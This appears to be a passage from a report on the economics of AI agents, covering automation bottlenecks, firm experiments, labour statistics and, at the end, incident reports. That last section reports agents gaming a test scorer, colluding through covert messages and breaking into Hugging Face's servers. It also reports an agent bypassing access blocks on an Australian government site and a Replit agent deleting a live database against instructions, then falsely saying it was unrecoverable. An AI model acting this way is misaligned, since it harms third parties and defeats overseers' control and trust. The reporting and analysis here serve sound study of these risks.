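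Quality can create a similar limit. In Michael Kremer's O-ring model, one failed step ruins the whole product. *Artificial Intelligence and work*, a 2022 review, quotes David Autor's conclusion that automating some steps makes the remaining human ones more valuable. Suppose a task has four machine steps and one human step, and each machine step improves from 90% to 99% reliability. The chance that all four machine steps succeed rises from 66% to 96%, so any improvement in the human step is worth almost 50% more.

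Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to this argument. In a simple version, a worker divides eight hours between two tasks. A task that gets all eight hours has a quality of 1, one that gets four hours has a quality of 0.5, and the value of the output is the two qualities multiplied. A worker who does both tasks and splits the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine that does one task at a quality of only 0.3 raises the value to 0.3, because the worker can spend the whole day on the other task. The machine is worth using even though it does its task worse than the worker did.

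Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise while automation is partial. They also find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together to benefit, and that common measures of a job's "exposure" to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace. These results assume that the qualities of tasks multiply, so that one task done poorly reduces the value of the others. That assumption does not hold if a firm can sell the output of each task separately.

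Pay for the remaining step rises only if workers who can do it are also scarce. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the strength of bottlenecks depends on how poorly tasks substitute for one another and on whether workers can move to the tasks that remain. If all the clerks whom agents displace can approve invoices, competition among them may keep wages down even though approval has become more valuable to the firm.

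A firm can also overestimate how much work its agents have removed. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that success on routine cases does not show whether the exceptions left to people take more work than average. If an agent handles 90% of invoices, but the other 10% already took half of the clerks' time, the agent saves at most half of their time.

The bottleneck argument also applies to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. Economic growth would speed up substantially only after machines had taken over the vast majority of such bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that past automation helped mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines on a growing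 share of tasks. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk by Markus' Academy, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the two groups disagree about growth largely because economists expect bottlenecks to remain serious. The arithmetic of weak links is largely undisputed, but it is unclear which links AI will be unable to take over, and for how long. If agents learn to choose hypotheses as well as test them, the bottleneck in Jones's example would disappear. This seems not to have happened by August, when high-level planning was still a very small part of what researchers delegated in OpenAI's records.

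Even a capable machine can take a long time to spread when the rest of an organisation depends on the task it replaces. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied how AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching. Connecting calls was a narrow task, but the company took nearly a century to automate it because so much of its business was built around the operators.

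### Working alone or giving advice

Many firms have less experienced staff handle routine cases and pass the hard ones to an expert. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a model of such firms. The paper offers the closest formal comparison between an agent and a system that only produces text for a person to use.

In the model, each person has a knowledge level *z* between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, a solver. Each question uses up a fraction *h* of the solver's time, so one solver can support

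1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*)) workers

If workers solve 60% of problems themselves and ask a solver about the rest, and each question takes half a unit of the solver's time, the solver can support five workers. More knowledgeable workers ask fewer questions, so a solver can support more of them.

Ide and Talamàs then compare autonomous AI, which can do the jobs itself or answer workers' questions, with non-autonomous AI, which can only answer questions. The table applies their formulas to the values in their illustrations. Knowledge is spread evenly across the population, *h* is one half, and the AI solves either 42.5% of problems ("basic") or 85% ("advanced"). A wage of 1 equals the value of one completed job.

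| Kind of AI | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Basic, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable workers because it competes with them for routine work. It also leaves them with less knowledgeable help, because the best problem solvers earn more by supervising AI. Advanced autonomous AI makes good help cheap, so both the least and the most knowledgeable workers gain. In either case, workers whose knowledge equals the AI's lose, because firms can rent a perfect substitute for them.

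Advice-only AI doesn't compete with people for routine jobs. Computing power is abundant in the model and can only be used for advice with this kind of AI, so advice becomes free and the least knowledgeable workers keep the gain. The most knowledgeable people would prefer autonomous AI, which can do routine work for them. Total output is also higher with autonomous AI, so a regulator who limited autonomy would reduce inequality but also lose some output.

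These results depend on there being more jobs than people and AI can do together. In a version where computing power outstrips the available jobs, Ide and Talamàs find that everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. The gains at the top disappear if the AI knows as much as the most knowledgeable person. The model also assumes AI has a single level of knowledge, whereas real agents can be excellent at one part of a job and poor at the next.

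A text generator is close to the advice-only case because a person has to act on what it writes, although it can also do part of the job by drafting a document. Studies in which AI helped the least experienced workers most, such as a study of an assistant for customer-support staff, mainly tested this kind of AI. By Ide and Talamàs's reasoning, the same workers could be worse off with an agent that answers customers itself.

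### Firms, markets and agents

All of these theories take for granted which work a firm does itself. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy every service separately on a market. Part of the answer is that employing someone can be cheaper than using a market, where a buyer has to find suppliers, learn their prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them.

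In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that agents could do much of this work at very low cost, and that firms would then change what they make themselves and what they buy from others. An agent can request hundreds of quotes at once and keep many negotiations open for months, since waiting uses few resources. It can also make it worthwhile to arrange deals that were previously too small to bother with.

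Suppose the furniture firm spends $100 a trip delivering chairs in its own van, including $25 for scheduling and supervision. An outside carrier charges $90, but finding, negotiating with and checking the carrier costs another $20, so the firm does better with its own van. If agents cut that $20 to $5, the total cost of using the carrier falls to $95, and the firm should sell the van.

But agents can also schedule the firm's own deliveries. If they cut the scheduling cost from $25 to $10, a trip in the firm's van costs $85, and the firm should keep the van after all. Coase made a similar point about the telephone, which lowered the costs of both using markets and running firms. Whether firms shrink depends on which cost falls more, and nobody has established which one agents lower more.

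Demirer and colleagues provide some support for the second effect, though their theory concerns the boundaries between jobs inside a firm. Passing work to a colleague takes time because the colleague has to learn what has happened so far. AI can reduce this time by summarising the work and drafting the documentation, and faster handoffs favour narrower, more specialised jobs. But when AI carries out a chain of steps, the worker needs only the skill to check the result, which makes it cheaper to combine many steps in one job. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

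In the model by Ide and Talamàs, cheaper communication lets the best solvers support larger teams. If workers solve 60% of problems themselves, halving the time each question takes would let one solver support ten workers instead of five. That could make large organisations easier to run, apart from any work that AI does itself.

### Congestion and loyalty

Making transactions easier can make a market work worse. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for five of 100 jobs, so the average employer receives 50 applications. If agents make applying effortless and everyone applies for all 100 jobs, each employer receives 1,000 applications, but the number of jobs stays the same. Each applicant has a good reason to use an agent, while employers have the extra work of reading the applications.

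Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for such actions or limiting them. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI systems for reading their pages. A small fee per application would discourage people from applying for jobs they don't want, but it would restore some of the transaction costs that agents had removed. Employers could also use agents to read the applications, which would reduce congestion if those agents could tell good candidates from weak ones with well-written applications.

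Sellers may also adapt by making their prices harder for agents to compare, for example with complicated fees. Price differences between shops persisted after the internet made comparison easy, although many economists had expected them to disappear. When products differ, better matching can support higher prices, because a buyer who has found exactly the right chair is less willing to switch to a cheaper one.

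The savings depend above all on the assumption that the agent serves the person or firm using it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies to its visitors. A platform's own agent is convenient and has access to better data, but the platform may steer it toward products that earn more commission. A user's own agent can compare several platforms, though a platform may block it or slow it down.

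Steering can cost more than the agent saves. If a marketplace's agent cuts the furniture firm's cost of finding a carrier from $20 to $5 but chooses one that charges $115 instead of $90, the firm pays $120 a trip in total instead of $110. The firm might not notice, since it no longer does the search that would reveal the cheaper carrier. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair.

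Even a loyal agent has to know what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the owner mostly cares about price and speed, with buying one, where the commute, the schools, the light and many other things may matter. An agent can misjudge any of these, and the buyer may not be able to state them all in advance. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to delegate more readily when their preferences are simple. By that reasoning, the furniture firm can safely let an agent reorder a standard screw at the lowest price long before it can let one choose a new chair supplier.

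## Experiments in firms, company data and labour statistics

In theories of delegation, the predicted effects on output and wages vary widely with how often agents fail and how much checking they need. To find out which effects occur, researchers must compare work done with AI to similar work done without it. Randomised experiments offer the cleanest comparison because they assign access to the AI at random.

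### Early experiments with text

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) had 453 professionals do short writing tasks typical of their occupations. Half, chosen at random, got access to ChatGPT, which cut their time by 40% and raised the quality of their writing by 18%.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers while a software firm gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which covers an experiment with AI assistance at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, reports that such help can disrupt the work of top performers.

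*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments in which companies gave a random subset of developers a program that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, the program raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 46%.

In all these studies, the AI's text had no effect until a person used it. A firm that delegates the task itself to an AI agent also needs to know how customers react to the agent and how much work it takes for a person to take over halfway.

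### An agent for customer service

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI customer-service agent on its shopping platform Taobao, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise the agent, which handled standard requests by itself. These workers could take over a chat at any time, and a monitoring program handed them chats when a request exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. They handled non-standard requests themselves, while the 345 workers in the control group handled every request themselves.

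| Type of chat | Change in duration | Change in rating (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | −16.8% | −0.41 |
| Other requests | −1.8% | +0.09 |
| All | −3.2% | Not significant |

Customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. The small gains on other requests probably arose because workers had fewer standard chats to handle and so switched away from the remaining ones less often.

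The agent finished only 35% of its chats without human help. Those chats were 65% shorter than similar ones handled by people, and customers were no more likely to come back for more help, but they rated the chats 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's communication style.

People took over the other 65% of chats, which then lasted longer than if a person had handled them from the start. They took 9.5% longer when the worker chose to step in, 19% longer when the agent had reached its limits, and 41% longer when the program had detected frustration. All the time saved on standard requests therefore came from the 35% of chats that the agent finished alone.

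Frustrated customers gave ratings 0.93 points lower, and their rate of repeat contact rose by six percentage points. The program usually detected frustration late in the chat, and workers who took over at that point wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. These figures are less certain than the overall results, because the researchers had to match each escalated chat with one from the control group that was similar in customer, time and type of problem, and the two customers may not have been equally frustrated.

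The agent ran on technology from 2024, so a current one would probably finish more chats alone. But when a better model does have to hand off a chat, the customer will still have lost time with an agent that couldn't help.

### An agent for sales

A newer, vendor-run trial had better results. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales agent from Tannenbaum's own company, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Javo tells visitors that it is an AI, answers questions, searches the catalogue and can fill a cart or start a booking. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no agent, Javo, or an agent that used GPT-5.2 and the same tools as Javo. On 20 sites, some visitors could chat with the site's human staff instead.

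Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Of the people who chatted with it, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with human staff.

The revenue figure is more reliable than the comparison with staff because it includes every visitor randomly assigned to Javo, even those who ignored it. The staff comparison covers only people who chose to chat, and the people who choose to chat with an AI may differ from those who choose to chat with a person. The company that sells the agent also ran the trial, so an independent test would be more convincing.

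### Job interviews

In *Voice AI in Firms*, the largest independent experiment on delegating a whole step of a business process to AI, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test, and a human recruiter decided whether to make an offer.

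In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, or about ten more offers per thousand applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the agent would do worse.

Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. This suggests that recruiters did not make more offers simply by letting in weaker applicants, who should have left early more often. Less strict recruiting was a possible explanation because recruiters gave AI-led interviews higher scores than their own. According to the abstract of the 2026 version by Jabarian and Henkel, the productivity of the hired workers did not decline.

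The researchers attribute the results to the AI interviewer's consistency. Its interviews covered more topics on average than those led by humans, but only a slightly higher share met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview (42% against 39%). Applicants found the AI less natural, but 78% of those given a choice picked it. Reports of gender discrimination were less common with the AI (3.3% against 6.0%).

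About 5% of applicants ended the interview with the agent because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview. The handoff again added work, because a recruiter who conducted the interview already knows what the applicant said.

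Some applicants may also never start an AI interview. *Better Together* (2025) reports that all 4,323 applicants for four jobs were invited to one, and only 1,108 completed it. There was no comparison group invited to human interviews, so that number doesn't show how many people the AI put off.

Job interviews are a favourable case for an agent because they follow a guide, are repeated thousands of times, and inform a decision that a person makes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

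### The experiment that developers no longer wanted to join

The best-known experiment on AI in software development found that AI tools made developers slower. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers for METR as they worked on 246 tasks in large, mature projects, with which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

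The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). This gap is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own speedup.

METR (2026) ran a second experiment, starting in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI now took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and took the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

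The main problem was that developers had come to rely on AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five of them take nine hours and the other five take two. AI then cuts the total time by 45%, from 100 hours to 55. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the experiment measures a cut of 10%.

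METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some tasks assigned to the group without AI were never completed. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, but then even more of them might refuse to take part.

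### A company that doubled its code changes

Studies of company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they lack random assignment. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product.

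The company's 802 developers made 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average number per active developer per month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated.

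The rest of the doubling happened to everyone at once in early 2026. Better models or AI reviewers may have caused it, but so may something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of AI as a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower estimate depends on the method, since two other methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% increase was not statistically significant. The researchers think those methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

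A public target also gives developers a reason to split their work into more pieces. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI may write longer code than necessary, so longer pull requests aren't necessarily more valuable.

Reviewers had trouble keeping up. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but poorly designed code can take years to cause trouble.

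*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

### From code to released software

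A firm earns nothing from a pull request until customers use the result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

The study separates three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. This is how much each measure of output grew after developers had adopted all three:

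| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Headlines often cite the 180% increase in commits, but releases increased by only 30%. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents working alongside developers raised them by 20%. Agents that work alone therefore added little to releases, although they raised the increase in commits from 140% to 180%.

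Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human steps that follow coding, such as review and release, in line with the bottleneck argument. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and later human work. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and zero means not at all. If the two inputs count equally, doubling the amount of code at this elasticity, with no extra human work, would raise final output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

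Other factors could explain part of the gap. Developers who release on a fixed schedule may put more improvements into each release. Some of the extra lines and commits may be padding. Agents that work alone are also recent, so projects begun with them may not have reached a release yet.

The researchers checked four app marketplaces to see whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps had grown, strongly in two marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, so they would miss an agent that connects the furniture firm's ledger to its warehouse records.

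### Why the results differ

Older code and earlier models may help explain why METR found a slowdown while He and colleagues found a speedup. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's first experiment used mature projects and earlier models.

The two studies also measure different things. Suppose a developer does three tasks one after another, spending five hours on each. With three agents running at once, the developer finishes all three after six hours. Each task has taken 20% longer, but the developer has done 15 hours of work in six. METR's method is poorly suited to parallel work like this, while counting pull requests reflects the increased output.

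Counting changes treats a trivial change and a large one as equal. Epoch AI instead had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of their days, contributors produced changes estimated to need more than 24 hours of such work. These estimates measure the size of a change, not its value to users.

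The studies conflict more seriously over who benefits. In customer support, novices gained the most from AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gain was similar for junior and senior engineers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of about 160,000 GitHub developers in which less experienced programmers used AI the most, but only experienced ones became more productive. The two jobs might differ because an AI support assistant can pass on the best workers' habits, while a programmer needs enough knowledge to spot bad code. No study has compared the two jobs using the same method.

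### How many firms use agents

The economic effect of these gains depends on how many firms use agents, which official statistics are not detailed enough to show. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) reviews the data the US government collects about AI at work. The best-known figure comes from the Census Bureau, which regularly asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The share that said they did rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, according to Anthropic's September 2025 report on the use of Claude.

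Those figures are more than a year old, and the share has probably risen since. The question listed machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a firm could answer yes because it had a phone menu that recognises speech.

Adoption rates are much higher in private surveys about agents. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of senior executives at leading companies in which 35% said they had adopted AI agents by 2023, and another 44% planned to do so soon. Large companies adopt technology earlier than the small firms that make up most of the Census count. Few systems in 2023 could carry out several steps reliably, so many of these executives were probably referring to chatbots.

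"Adopted" can mean anything from a pilot to full use. On 31 August 2024, Alibaba was testing its agent with 302 workers, and the next day it extended the agent to its whole customer-service workforce of about 38,000. Even then, fewer than 10% of chats were suitable for the agent. Surveys would be more useful if they measured what share of a process agents complete instead of counting adopters. OpenAI's usage records suggest the share is low, since few users at typical business customers connect its agents to company tools.

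### Missing office jobs

If agents replace workers, the effect should eventually appear in employment statistics. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-research organisation, and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to firms not hiring rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

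About half of the 1.5 million is an actual fall in employment. The other half depends on the assumption that office jobs would have kept growing as they did before 2020. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) lists other reasons for the decline, including companies streamlining after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

The institute's chief economist, Levanon (2026), adds in slides from the *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness* that the working-age population has stopped growing and that immigration policy has had a major effect. A shortage of workers could slow hiring everywhere, but it doesn't explain why office jobs fell while other jobs grew. Overhiring fits that pattern better, though it becomes less convincing the longer the decline lasts.

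Employment in the main white-collar industries began to fall in late 2022, about two years before agents improved rapidly. Agents therefore can't have started the decline, although they may be prolonging it.

Companies attribute only a small share of layoffs to AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off well over a million people a month. The bank also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its trend would predict.

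Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors may prefer that explanation to weak sales. They may also avoid mentioning AI to prevent bad publicity. In either case, they usually don't say whether an agent took over a job or the remaining staff got more done with a chat assistant. The layoff count also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire, although the Burning Glass Institute finds most of the effect in hiring.

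Studies that compare occupations or industries disagree about employment. *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (이, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a Goldman Sachs analysis from August in which jobs had grown more slowly since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI. The pattern was clearest in Germany, Australia and the United States, and strongest for call centres and new recruits.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment across 321 US occupations up to 2025. However, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations that use AI heavily, with the largest declines among low earners. Low earners' pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so the end of that boom might explain part of the result. The paper measures exposure to AI by how people use Claude, which for most of this period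 meant chatting with it.

### Call centres

Call centres should show the effects of agents early, because much of the work consists of standard requests like those in Alibaba's experiment. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Employment fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since 2009.

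Other figures show growth in outsourcing employment. Firms in the Philippines, a centre of the industry, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry's association says they added about 60,000 workers that year, a rise of roughly 3%. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, who argues that AI is helping the industry expand.

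Both can be true if companies are moving calls from rich countries to cheaper ones, since employment then falls in the first group and rises in the second. Moving the work doesn't by itself reduce the worldwide total, so something else must explain the 5.3% decline. Plausible causes include chatbots that answer simple questions, and websites and apps that let customers solve problems themselves. The Philippine figures also include other outsourced office work, which could grow while call centres shrink.

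The decline began when most automated customer service still consisted of chatbots. An agent that can issue a refund or change a booking could replace more of a worker's job than a chatbot that only explains the procedure. To separate their effects, researchers would need to know which kind of system each call centre uses, and headcounts don't include that information.

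## Incident reports, and how the risks differ from those of text

Harmful text usually needs a reader to act on it, and that reader has a chance to notice the mistake. If a chatbot misstates a refund policy, for example, it does no harm until a customer relies on the answer. An agent that issues the wrong refund, however, has already moved the money. An agent's actions take effect at once and may be impossible to undo, and copies of the same agent may take thousands of actions in a day.

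Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe four characteristics that make a system more of an agent:

- **Underspecification:** people give it a goal without saying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
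- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

The combination of the four characteristics matters most. A factory robot can work for days without an operator, but it affects only the product in front of it, so Chan and colleagues don't count it as an agent. An agent with access to the furniture firm's bank account and an instruction to clear all unpaid invoices by Friday has all four.

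Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Each category looks different when the system acts:

| Category | Harm through text | Harm through action |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | A scam email persuades someone to send money | An agent breaks into a company's computers |
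| Malfunction | A lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case | An agent sends a user's private photo to an outside service |
| Systemic risk | People stop checking what AI tells them | Pricing software pushes up rents across a country |

The rent example comes from Chan and colleagues, who cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher US housing costs. Each rent could look reasonable on its own, so this kind of harm rarely produces an incident report. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem within single long runs, where steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an outcome nobody would approve.

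### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began during a July 2026 test in which OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

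OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

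Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had read the ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so they could have passed by just submitting them.

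OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes agents looking up solutions online more. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI also says that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going long after they had the flag. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many models in the planning tests described earlier also failed to refuse impossible tasks, but those failures produced only useless plans.

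The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to the police.

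OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the timeline. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

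METR's numbers are more certain than its account of motives. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. To read them, the team relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not catch Sol lying about the transcripts, but says it might not have noticed. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the attacking agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

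### Two smaller incidents

The agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, but an incident in Australia is evidence that agents with other tasks also break into systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*, the agent got past repeated access blocks on a government website for Medicare statistics, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

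The direct harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But the public learned of the breach only in September, and Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking too long to reveal it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). A text generator that couldn't find the same figures might have misled its user by inventing them, but it would not have breached the government's server.

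An agent can also turn text into an action by sending it. For example, a tip that an agent invents about an unsolved murder would be harmless as a draft on someone's screen. But if the agent submits it to a police website, detectives could believe it and waste time on it or question an innocent person.

Ordinary business failures get less attention. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin was able to restore it. The deletion took effect immediately, whereas the false statement would have made him lose the data only if he had believed it. Replit responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones,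 an old precaution in software development.

The shop agents described earlier mostly lost money in a less dramatic way, by giving customers too many discounts.

### How often such things happen

These reports prove that agents can break into real systems and delete a customer's data. They can't show how often this happens without a count of the runs that had no incidents. A database of incidents can grow because agents fail more often, people use them more, or journalists have become more interested.

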